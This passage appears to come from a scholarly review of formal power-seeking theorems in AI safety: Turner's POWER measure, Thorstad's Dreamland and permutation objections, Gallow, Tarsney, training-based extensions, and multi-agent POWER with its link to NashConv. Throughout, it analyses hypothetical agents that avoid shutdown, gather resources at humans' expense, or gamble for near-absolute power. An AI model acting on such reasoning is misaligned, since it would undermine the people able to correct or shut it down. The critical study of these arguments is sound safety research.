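Turner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while the probability of being optimal reflects something like the median. The lounge is the best place for a third of the goals, and for those it is worth 1/4 more per step on average than the better of the two rooms. Averaged over all goals, this gives the 1/12 gap in POWER. For the other two-thirds, a patient agent loses almost no value by detouring through the lounge, so the detour barely lowers the average. But it is still suboptimal for those goals, so going to the lounge is optimal for only a third of all goals.

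POWER passes the test implied by Gallow's warning, since an agent can have a good reason to turn it down. However, knowing that an action leads to more POWER is not enough to predict that agents will take it. The prediction does follow for a patient agent at a fork where the actions lead to separate sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Walking into the lounge is reversible in this sense, because the agent can still reach everything it could reach from the corridor.

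### How often the symmetry holds

Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries behind propositions 6.6 and 6.9 as "hard-to-satisfy", and even the three-place building does not satisfy them for some comparisons. The hall has the maximum POWER under every distribution, but proposition 6.6 cannot be used to show that it has at least as much as the workshop. An agent going from the workshop to the locked room passes through all three places. No policy that starts in the hall does this, so no relabelling can produce a match. The part of proposition 6.9 about optimal actions also does not apply to a choice between the workshop and the locked room, because the agent could wait in the hall and go to either of them later.

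Theorem 6.13 is less demanding because it ignores the path an agent takes to its long-run states. Turner and colleagues expect it to apply to many reinforcement learning environments, which tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its RSDs fall into three similar sets, one for each room.

Irregular randomness can still break the symmetry the theorem requires, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lift on the left takes the agent to one of two sealed rooms, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while a door on the right lets it choose any of a hundred sealed rooms. The right-hand side clearly offers more, but the theorem does not apply, because relabelling the rooms cannot turn a certain outcome into a 0.9–0.1 gamble. The conclusion still holds in this case. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms on the left with those of any two on the right,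 the earlier argument works, because a free choice between two rooms is worth at least as much as a lottery over them. The symmetry is therefore sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would cover sets of RSDs that are "almost similar".

### What counts as a state

The symmetries also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, which is a harder problem. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic asked Turner to imagine adding a log that records every action the agent has taken and affects nothing else. With the log, two situations that used to be the same state are different states if the agent reached them by different actions.

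Suppose the agent in the building always has three actions. In the locked room none of them does anything, so without the log there is only one state there. With the log, there are three possible states after one step and nine after two, both in the locked room and everywhere else. If each of these new states gets an independent reward from the same distribution, every state has exactly the same POWER, including those in the locked room and the hall.

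Turner accepted this and replied that the instrumental convergence thesis does not hold for most goals over states that include the log, since a reward function that can depend on the whole history can reward any sequence of actions. One such goal might reward an agent for pushing twice on the locked door and then waiting. But if the original goals carry over to the new model, so that rewards ignore the log, the agent behaves as it did before and still tends to avoid being shut down. Turner thought the goals people might want to give an agent would be structured in some such way, rather than being random preferences over histories.

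The critic found it implausible that adding a log with no effects could make the thesis false. He also argued that complex environments might already contain such a log, since in a deterministic world with reversible physics one could in principle work out the past from the present. Turner answered that the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up, whereas a destroyed agent cannot affect what a security camera films. The critic suggested replacing the destroyed agent with a robot shut in a small box, where it can still move but cannot influence anything outside. They did not reach agreement.

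Turner's reply is plausible as a claim about goals, but it gives up some of what made the theorems attractive. Counting over orbits was meant to avoid judging which goals are likely. A goal that ignores the log is in the same orbit as many goals that reward particular strings of useless actions, so the count treats them all alike. Setting those other goals aside requires a view about which differences between states an agent is likely to care about.

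### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a related construction to attack the conclusion about shutdown. In his Dreamland Problem, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each standing for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures in either wing at the fork. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left or right, for most distributions and at every discount rate. So the argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown also shows that they tend to enter Dreamland, which amounts to shutdown for everyone else.

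Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger they describe has an easy technical fix, since we could give agents a Dreamland. If they reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same and value them about equally, they have stopped counting states, but the claim that agents avoid shutdown relied on counting shutdown as one state among many. If an agent would treat a thousand sheep-counting states like one shutdown state, we can infer little about what it will do from the fact that a model represents shutdown as one state. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the idea that the agent would see through the ruse.

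The proposed fix would be unreliable in practice. An agent that wants to make paper clips and gives every state in Dreamland a reward of zero has no reason to go there, however large the network is. Most permutations of its goal would send it there, but the agent acts on the goal it has. The argument about shutdown has the same weakness, because an agent whose actual goal favours being switched off will act on that goal even if most permutations of it do not favour shutdown.

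A defender of the theorems can still say that people build agents to do things such as make products or answer questions, and that goals of this kind distinguish between many states of the outside world but hardly at all between ways of counting sheep in Dreamland. On that assumption, an agent would have reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. The assumption is reasonable for the goals that designers are likely to produce, but it does not follow from the symmetry of the environment.

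## The choice of a distribution over rewards

We have to say which goals agents are likely to have before we can argue that they would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. POWER also depends on how likely each goal is, which is given by the distribution D. Turner and colleagues point out that even the shutdown state has maximal POWER if D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only shutdown.

Much less weight on the goal of being shut down is enough to give shutdown more POWER than another state. Suppose each possible goal rewards just one of the eight states in the example where a fork leads to shutdown, a left wing or a right wing. If D gives the goal of being shut down a probability of 0.3 and each of the other seven goals 0.1, shutdown has a POWER of 0.3. The lower right room has only 0.2, because an agent there can satisfy either of two goals, by staying or by moving to the upper room.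 If the other goals remain equally likely, shutdown has more POWER than that room whenever its own goal has a probability above 2/9.

Counting over orbits is meant to remove this dependence. The orbit of D contains eight distributions, one for each goal that could have the probability of 0.3. Shutdown has more POWER than the lower right room under one of them, and less under the other seven. The result is the same whichever distribution we start from, but it depends on counting all eight equally. Someone who is 90% sure that designers will produce the distribution that favours shutdown should expect shutdown to have more POWER.

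Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function in the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems do not support.

They also leave open how strong the tendency is, asking whether an environment with a million suitable swaps of rewards creates stronger incentives than an environment with one. It does if the swaps lead to different goals. Suppose each goal that favours the smaller set of options has k partners that favour the larger set, and no two goals share a partner. Then at least k/(k+1) of the goals that favour either set favour the larger one. This minimum is half when k is 1, two-thirds when k is 2, and nearly all when k is a million.

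### Thorstad's objection to permutations

Thorstad argues that even a very lopsided count would be little evidence about behaviour, because permutations of an agent's goal are "motivationally inert". His example is an agent that values the eight states at (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), in the order shutdown, the fork, the left entrance, the lower and upper left rooms, the right entrance, and the lower and upper right rooms. This agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the 3 with the last 1 gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), and a patient agent with those values goes right. Swapping it with the first 2 instead gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), and a patient agent goes left. Of the 1,680 distinct permutations, a fully patient agent avoids shutdown in 1,210. Shutdown is its single best option in 321 and ties for best in the other 149.

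Thorstad accepts the mathematics. His first premise is that an agent acts on the goal it has, which is also why Dreamland was an unreliable fix. This agent therefore shuts down. The other permutations can matter only if they describe agents that could easily have existed instead. On this reading, the designers were lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment would have produced one of the 1,210 agents that avoid shutdown.

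Thorstad's other premise is that a permutation of an agent's values may be very different from any values the agent could easily have had. Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning or training, so it cannot show otherwise. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he finds it implausible that a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two numbers. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping has the highest value in only six of the 24 permutations, but adding these crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

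The first premise is clearly right. The second shows that counting permutations cannot replace an account of training, but it does not show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown. Here Thorstad relies on the idea that a superintelligent agent needs only imperfect moral learning to conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. An agent could reach this conclusion without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites good evidence that existing systems can reproduce many humanlike moral judgments, but on motivation he mainly insists that the burden of proof is on the other side. In the later paper, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence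 that it understands the objection, but only weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means to act.

Thorstad also thinks that the theorems support the wrong conclusion. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some value so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Most people want money, for example, but very few rob banks, because most people also care about fairness and other people.

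Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent could value keeping its options open without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe. Seeking POWER may also put an agent in the best position to help humanity, or to drink green tea. This objection seems right, but avoiding shutdown is not harmless, because it brings the agent into conflict with whoever can shut it down. How far the agent would take that conflict depends on what else it values.

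The 2024 working paper covers more theorems than its 2026 successor. It also examines a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe and is willing to drain regions it is indifferent to. The working paper raises five challenges. Three are that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe, that they assume almost nothing about designers, and that they consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation. The other two, the shift from one premise to another and the possibility of an easy technical fix, reappear in the 2026 paper alongside the argument about permutations. The 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues and adds a reply to the informal argument that badly aligned agents will seek power.

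### Random desires over whole worlds

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also models ignorance about an agent's goals, but without permutations. Gallow assigns each world, meaning a complete way things might turn out, a number for how much the agent values it. A world can include facts about what the agent chose, so an agent may dislike interrupting its calculations to seize resources. Gallow assumes that the value we expect the agent to assign is the same for every world, that our uncertainty about each value is symmetric around that expectation, and that learning how much the agent values one world gives us no information about how much it values another.

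In any single decision, the agent is therefore as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. Reflecting every desire around the expected value, so that a world 3 above it becomes 3 below, reverses the agent's preference, and the reflected desires are exactly as probable as the originals. So in a one-off choice between exterminating humanity and leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

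With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose our uncertainty about the value of each world has the same normal distribution. The value of an act that is certain to bring about one world then has the full spread of that distribution. A fair gamble between two worlds has only 0.71 of that spread, and one among three worlds has 0.58, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. Acts that leave less to chance are therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The differences can be small, as in one of Gallow's illustrations, where the probabilities that each of three acts is best are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is a quarter when there are three.

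Gallow finds two more biases when decisions come in sequence. The first is towards waiting. Suppose there are five prizes, and an agent can take today's or wait for tomorrow's. If its desires for them come from the same distribution, it waits on the first day with probability 4/5, since today's prize is its favourite only one time in five. The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent can choose between a and b if it keeps its desires, but will certainly pick a if it changes them. It then prefers to keep them with probability 2/3, because keeping them lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one.

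Turner and colleagues would agree with Gallow that random goals favour keeping choices open, but Gallow denies that this amounts to seeking power or even survival. Suppose an agent with random goals can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the agent commits to a plan at the outset, it is much more likely to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

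This result depends on treating survival after one round and survival after two as different worlds with independent values. If the agent cared only about whether it was alive at the end, it would take the safe option for half of its possible goals. The action log raised the same difficulty for Turner. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that his way of spreading probabilities over desires was the place to object, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead.

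### What training might produce

Turner and colleagues warned in 2021 that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Later work has tried to make the theorems more applicable to trained agents in three ways.

Turner himself addressed the problem of irrelevant differences between states by defining rewards over features. Suppose a factory agent must choose between a production line that makes only red paint and one that can make blue or green. Its goal assigns a weight to a litre of each colour, and both lines make the same amount. If we permute the three weights, the second line is at least as good as the first in at least two-thirds of cases, because the highest weight usually falls on blue or green. Turner's example of rewards over features has the same lower bound.

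This also deals with Dreamland, since none of its states contains any paint. However, the conclusions now depend on the choice of features and the signs of their weights. If all three colours have negative weights, the agent prefers shutdown under every permutation of those weights, because it would rather make no paint. The approach assumes that training produces a goal defined over a few features the modeller has identified, and it leaves open which weights training will produce.

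Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetable decision-makers extends the argument to the training process. A process is retargetable, roughly, if permuting one of its inputs, such as the reward function the designers specify, redirects the resulting agent towards the larger set of options often enough. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because the permuted inputs are ones that designers could have chosen. But designers do not choose inputs at random. If most of the available settings lead to power-seeking, we cannot infer from that proportion how hard it is for designers to find one that doesn't. Programmers, for example, write working programs even though most strings of characters are not working programs.

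*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Under some simplifying assumptions, it shows that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the agent in Thorstad's example trained only at the fork and in the left wing, and that this fixed the values of those four states at 0, 0, 2 and 2. The remaining values, 3, 0, 1 and 1, could belong to shutdown and the three states of the right wing in any order. A fully patient agent then prefers shutdown only if shutdown has the 3, which happens in a quarter of the arrangements. In another quarter, the right entrance has the 3, but the agent cannot stay there, so it goes left. In the remaining half, it goes right.

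This brings training into the model, as Thorstad asked, but the figure of three-quarters assumes that what the agent learned in the left wing has no bearing on how it values anything else. That would be false of a system that generalises well, and may be false of one that generalises badly. Thorstad mentions an agent that had trained by opening chests with keys. In a new environment with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Its goal fitted its training, but was simple and rather natural, far from a random assignment of values to unfamiliar states. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Neither he nor the defenders of the theorems can settle this by counting, because it depends on how training shapes goals, which has to be studied by experiment.

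### When power leaves options unranked

Tarsney asks how much one can predict while assuming as little as possible about an agent's goals. He models a decision as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities for the outcomes are random. He assumes that permuting the outcomes does not change the distribution of utilities, that every region of possible utilities has positive probability, and that complete indifference has probability zero. Unlike Gallow, he does not require the utilities to be independent.

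He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if an agent choosing between two of them is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold under every distribution that meets his conditions.

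Tarsney measures an agent's power in a situation by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about. He compares four ways to define when one such set is larger than another.

| Situation A offers more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Strict |
| A's set surrounds B's, extending beyond it in every direction | Absolute |
| The first condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
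| The second condition holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Money might give power in the second sense if it increased an agent's chance of success at whatever it tried to do. The third definition is the closest to Turner and colleagues' idea of containing a copy, and it is only weakly convergent. To show this, Tarsney gives a choice between going up and going down. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more power, because swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, any agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two directions are equally likely.

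None of these definitions ranks every pair of situations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first situation and 5/6 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so it prefers the second. Most agents will therefore choose the first situation if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please, even though both distributions over rewards treat the four outcomes symmetrically.

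Even if we treat all outcomes alike, the choice of D still matters, because POWER can rank all states only once D is fixed. POWER gives higher values to states where an agent can avoid disasters if D represents mostly easily satisfied agents, and to states where it can secure a rare prize if D represents mostly demanding ones.

The problem largely disappears when an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney points out that expected utility changes continuously, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. An agent that expects little otherwise may therefore accept large risks to get there. Suppose near-absolute power has a utility of 0.99 and a failed attempt has a utility of 0. An agent that can already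 expect 0.6 should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 61%, while an agent that can expect only 0.05 needs a chance of just over 5%.

Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that could plausibly come to dominate everyone else than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power often means giving up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

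### Goals that concern other people

Many ordinary goals depend on what happens to other people or what they think. Someone might want a house and also want the neighbours to think they got it fairly. If rewards are independent across physical states, owning the house with the neighbours' approval and owning it with the neighbours furious get separate random values, and half of the possible goals favour the second. Under the same assumption, if we learn that an agent values approval when it owns a house, we can't infer anything about whether it values approval when it owns a car.

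Permuting rewards does not help. Suppose there are ten states, the neighbours approve of five, and a goal gives a reward of 1 to those five and 0 to the rest. Permuting these rewards produces an orbit of 252 goals. One consistently rewards approval, one consistently rewards disapproval, and the other 250 reward approval in some circumstances and disapproval in others. Fairness and other people's welfare have the same problem, since each is a pattern across many states that most permutations destroy.

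The definition of POWER allows D to include such patterns, and they can change the result. Suppose an agent can seize a site and settle in any of ten places, or share it and settle in any of three. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, seizing the site gives a POWER of about 0.91 and sharing it gives 0.75. If every reward function also subtracts a fixed amount for each step on which the agent's neighbours resent it, sharing gives more POWER once that amount exceeds 0.16.

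Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily obliterate all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power itself. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, he suggests, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction to power, so the weak and strict versions of convergence might still hold, although the absolute version would not. But we usually know something about the goals of a person, or of a system that people have trained to work with them, and given what we know, one may be more likely than the other.

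Other people also matter to an agent that doesn't care about them. Gallow observes that having more options than others can cause resentment and damage relationships, which an agent may rationally count as a disadvantage. He also doubts that an agent would have more choices if it got rid of people, because other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on it.

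## POWER in games where the other players' strategies are fixed

Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not know when an agent that seeks POWER leaves others with less of it. They cited earlier work in which an agent that minimised a person's empowerment acted as an adversary and one that maximised it was helpful. Their own theorems describe a single agent, so the model includes no other agent whose POWER could fall.

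Turner (2020) gives an older and less formal version of the conjecture in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A goal is unaligned, roughly, if the best ways of pursuing it are not what people want, and an event is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. Turner allows for exceptions, since an agent whose best policy is to do nothing causes no catastrophe, and an agent that simply wants to hurt people would cause one for a reason other than power-seeking.

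Turner claims only that if a goal leads to catastrophe, and the goal is not itself to do harm, power-seeking is usually the reason. Joe Collman, commenting on the post, thought its wording invited a stronger reading. An unaligned agent might still be dangerous without any incentive to seek power, just as people teleported to the Moon tend to die because they lack oxygen but would not necessarily survive if they had some.

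To show why power-seekers would conflict, Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They have the same reward function only in the sense that two coffee drinkers do, who will still compete for the last cup. Most of what Ogre might want requires resources, which Giant will withhold to protect its own position. Ogre can therefore gain power by removing Giant.

This argument depends on what Giant does. If Giant shared the resources and helped to produce more of them, Ogre might lose power by removing Giant. We therefore need an assumption about Giant's behaviour before we can say how much power Ogre has.

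### Three assumptions about the other agents

One can assume that the other players harm the agent as much as they can, that they follow fixed strategies, or that they respond to the agent's position. These assumptions can give different values for the agent's power even in the driving game, where each driver gets 1 if the cars pass safely and 0 if they collide.

If the oncoming driver does their worst, we need the minmax value. The lecture slides *Stochastic Games and Bayesian Games* define it as

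v_i = min_{s₋ᵢ} max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s₋ᵢ)

where s_i is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies, and u_i is player i's payoff. The others choose the strategies that leave player i with the least, given that player i will then respond as well as possible. In the driving game this is 1/2, because the worst the oncoming driver can do is pick a side at random.

If the oncoming driver has a fixed strategy of keeping left, the value is 1. If the oncoming driver can see which side the first driver takes and react, the value depends on what the oncoming driver wants. An ordinary motorist would let the first driver get 1 on either side. A prankster would use the advantage of moving last to hold the first driver to 0, which is below the minmax value.

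Turner says he first thought that power might be the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of the other players, which would mean that everyone else minmaxes the agent on whatever goal it picks. He decided that this "wasn't quite right" and made little progress until he began working with Jacob Stavrianos, whom he was mentoring. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) instead holds the other players' strategies fixed. Turner reasoned that the relevant situation is the current state in an MDP, and what the other players are going to do in a game played once.

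Turner does not explain what was wrong with the worst case, but money illustrates the problem. If every shopkeeper treated every customer as badly as possible, a banknote would buy nothing, and rich and poor customers would have equal power in the shops. The worst-case assumption leaves out most of the power that people get from others' ordinary cooperation.

Stavrianos makes a similar point using the example of a team working on a joint project. Your teammates usually neither carry out all your orders nor sabotage everything you try to do, because they have their own goals, which partly agree with yours. He therefore takes a Nash equilibrium as his guiding case.

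Fixing the other players' strategies has a drawback, which Adam Shimi raised in the comments on the post. We have to find out what the others will really do, whereas the worst case can be calculated from the rules of the game and the agent's payoffs. Some later measures combine the two kinds of assumption. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) models people as planning for the worst that an AI system might do, but it uses the system's actual policy, and the system's beliefs about how other people behave, to assess what those people can achieve.

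### The definition

Stavrianos and Turner start from a simplified version of POWER for one agent making one decision. If D is a distribution over reward functions and r(a) is the reward for action a, then

POWER_D = E_{r∼D}[max_a r(a)]

The setting with other players is a Bayesian game, in which player i's type t_i determines their reward function. The players choose actions simultaneously, and player i gets the reward r_i(t_i, a), where a lists everyone's actions. Player i's strategy is σ_i, and σ is the profile of all players' strategies.

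A player who knows their own type still has to average over the other players' types and any random choices they make. Write f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) for the reward player i can expect from action a_i after taking this average. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E_{t_i}[max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)]

For each goal, the player picks the best action against the strategies the others are using, and POWER averages the results over goals.

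In the earlier example, the oncoming driver is a prankster with probability 0.2, and everyone keeps left except pranksters. The first driver has a POWER of 0.8. The oncoming driver has a POWER of 1, because both a motorist and a prankster can get what they want from someone who always keeps left.

The definition can also represent a lender who has some idea of what an applicant intends, which an MDP leaves out. In a Bayesian game, the players' types can be correlated, so a lender's type could include a tip-off about whether an applicant means to repay. The lender's strategy would still be fixed, but an applicant who doesn't mean to repay would more often meet a lender who has been tipped off, and could expect fewer loans.

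However, the distribution of types now determines both the range of goals over which we measure a player's power and what the other players believe about that player's goal. If everyone knows that a trader wants only money, the trader has one type, and their POWER is the most money they can expect to make. To measure what the trader could do with other goals, we would have to add types that the other players consider possible, and those players might then treat the trader differently.

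A player's strategy affects the other players' POWER but not their own. In a game played once, a player therefore cannot seek POWER by choosing one action over another. Seeking POWER requires a game with several steps, in which an action can change the situation the player faces later. Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to such games, and Turner expected the extension to be natural. Other researchers later studied POWER in gridworlds with two agents.

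### Constant-sum games

The main result concerns games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and that it equals c exactly when the strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response for every type. The proof takes three lines:

Σ_i POWER(i, σ) = Σ_i E_{t_i}[max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)]

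≥ Σ_i E_{t_i} E_{a_i∼σ_i(t_i)}[f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)]

= E_t E_{a∼σ(t)}[Σ_i r_i(t_i, a)] = c

The second line replaces each player's best action with the action they actually take, which cannot give them more. The third line adds up the players' payoffs, which always total c. The two sides are equal only if no player could have done better, which is the definition of an equilibrium (ignoring types with zero probability).

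In Matching Pennies, player 1 wants the coins to match, and c is 0. At equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0 from any action, and the total POWER is 0. If both always play heads, they are not at equilibrium. Player 1 can get 1 by continuing to play heads, and player 2 can get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2.

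More generally, if player 1 plays heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's POWER is |2q − 1| and player 2's is |2p − 1|. Each player's POWER depends only on how predictable the other player is.

Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners. Each plays badly enough that the other could win by playing perfectly, so each has the power to win, although they cannot both win. He describes the lost reward as double-counted, because the player who makes a mistake could have avoided it and the opponent could have exploited it.

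The constant-sum condition restricts the players' goals because payoffs must add up to c for every combination of types that can occur. If the types are independent, player 1's type can change while the others' types stay the same, and the total remains c only if player 1's payoffs also stay the same. Each player then has in effect a single goal, so averaging over goals makes no difference.

In a two-player game, the players' goals can vary only together. For example, a coin toss could decide which player wants the pennies to match and which wants them to differ. Each player could then work out the other's goal from their own. The theorem therefore covers players who know they are opponents, but not players who are unsure.

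### Games in which both players can gain

In the driving game, the players have the same interests, and their total POWER can differ even between equilibria. If both keep left, each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2. In another equilibrium, both choose a side at random with equal probability. Each driver then passes safely half the time whatever they do, so each has a POWER of 1/2, and the total is 1.

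| Game | Strategies | Player 1's POWER | Player 2's POWER | Total | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | Both random | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Matching Pennies | Player 1 heads, player 2 random | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Matching Pennies | Both heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Driving | Both left | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Driving | Both random | ½ | ½ | 1 | Yes |
| Driving | Player 1 left, player 2 right | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |

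POWER is therefore not constant-sum in general, even at equilibrium. If two drivers who have been choosing a side at random agree to keep left, both gain POWER.

This also counts against Stavrianos and Turner's conjecture that when all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the most POWER each could have under any strategies. In the driving game that sum is 2, but the total at the random equilibrium is only 1. The conjecture does hold when the players coordinate on the outcome that is best for all of them.

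In the last row of the table, the drivers are about to crash, yet each has the highest possible POWER. Either driver could prevent the crash by changing sides, but if both did, they would still crash. Each player's POWER is correct on its own, but the total adds up results that cannot happen together.

In the network game, two users choose between correct and defective software, and one user can lower the other's POWER even though the game is not constant-sum. If user 2 runs the correct software, user 1's shortest possible delay is 0, so user 1's POWER is 0. If user 2 switches to the defective software, user 1's shortest possible delay is 3 milliseconds, and user 1's POWER falls to −3. The switch does not change user 2's own POWER.

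### Whether the theorem is obvious

Shimi was unimpressed at first. He thought the theorem formalized something obvious, that when someone plays better in a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it. He had expected the players' total POWER in a constant-sum game to be the same whatever strategies they used.

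POWER is how well a player could do if everyone else's strategies stayed the same, and several players can have high POWER at once. After rereading the post, Shimi concluded that Turner had at first pictured it as whether a player will win. Shimi had missed this distinction on his first reading, and it made him a bit more interested, though he still thought the post should have explained its motivation better.

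A stronger reason than Shimi's for calling the theorem unoriginal is that game theorists already had a measure of how far players are from equilibrium. This measure, NashConv, adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for learning in games, gives the formula. When the payoffs add up to c, the total POWER minus c equals NashConv. In Matching Pennies with both players always choosing heads, player 1 could gain nothing and player 2 could gain 2, which gives the same total of 2 as before. *ApproxED* (2023) states the corresponding property, that NashConv is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

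The mathematics was therefore familiar, and the contribution was to connect it with POWER. Turner valued the result mainly because it uses the same notion of power as the single-agent theorems. He compared it to instrumental convergence, which people had also found intuitive before anyone proved theorems about it.

In any of these games, constant-sum or not, total POWER equals the players' total expected payoff plus NashConv. At equilibrium no player can gain by switching strategies, so each player's POWER equals their expected payoff. There is then no difference between what players could get and what they do get, and that difference is a large part of the appeal of a dispositional measure.

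Daniel Kokotajlo objected that players in a constant-sum game have more total POWER the worse they all play, even though they are no better off. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner answered that this would be misleading because it would treat a varying quantity as constant. He thought our intuitions about power are wrong here, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

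Shares would not work well in any case. At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, the total is zero, so the shares are undefined. Adding 1 to every payoff would fix this without changing anyone's preferences, but it would also change the shares at other profiles. When player 1 always plays heads and player 2 plays at random, adding 1 changes their shares from 0 and 1 to one third and two thirds. Kokotajlo's underlying worry still seems right. The extra POWER away from equilibrium comes from the players' mistakes, so it makes little sense to treat the total as power they hold jointly.

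### Power-scarcity

Stavrianos and Turner hoped the theorem would lead to a general principle they called power-scarcity, which says that when one player gains POWER in a game with several agents, another tends to lose it. They also suggested that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take more of their opportunities, in line with Turner's earlier conjecture that sufficiently advanced agents fight over resources.

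The theorem gives some support to the first idea. Suppose two chess players will play perfectly from any position. If one of them goes from a lost position to a winning one, perhaps because the opponent blundered earlier, their POWER rises from −1 to 1 and the opponent's falls by the same amount. This compares two games whose payoffs add up to the same constant. Within a single two-player constant-sum game, POWER cannot pass from one player to the other at equilibrium, because a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. That payoff is also the player's minmax value, since an opponent who is trying to win is already minimizing it. The worst-case and fixed-strategy assumptions therefore give the same POWER at equilibrium.

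The second idea, that POWER grows scarcer as agents improve, is doubtful even in constant-sum games. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies chooses at random and player 2 always plays heads, so the total POWER is 1. If player 1 notices and starts always playing heads too, player 1's average payoff rises from 0 to 1, but player 1 also becomes predictable, so total POWER rises to 2. Player 2 can then switch to tails, player 1 can follow, and so on forever. Total POWER stays at 2 even though both players take every opportunity they see, and it falls to 0 only if they learn to be unpredictable.

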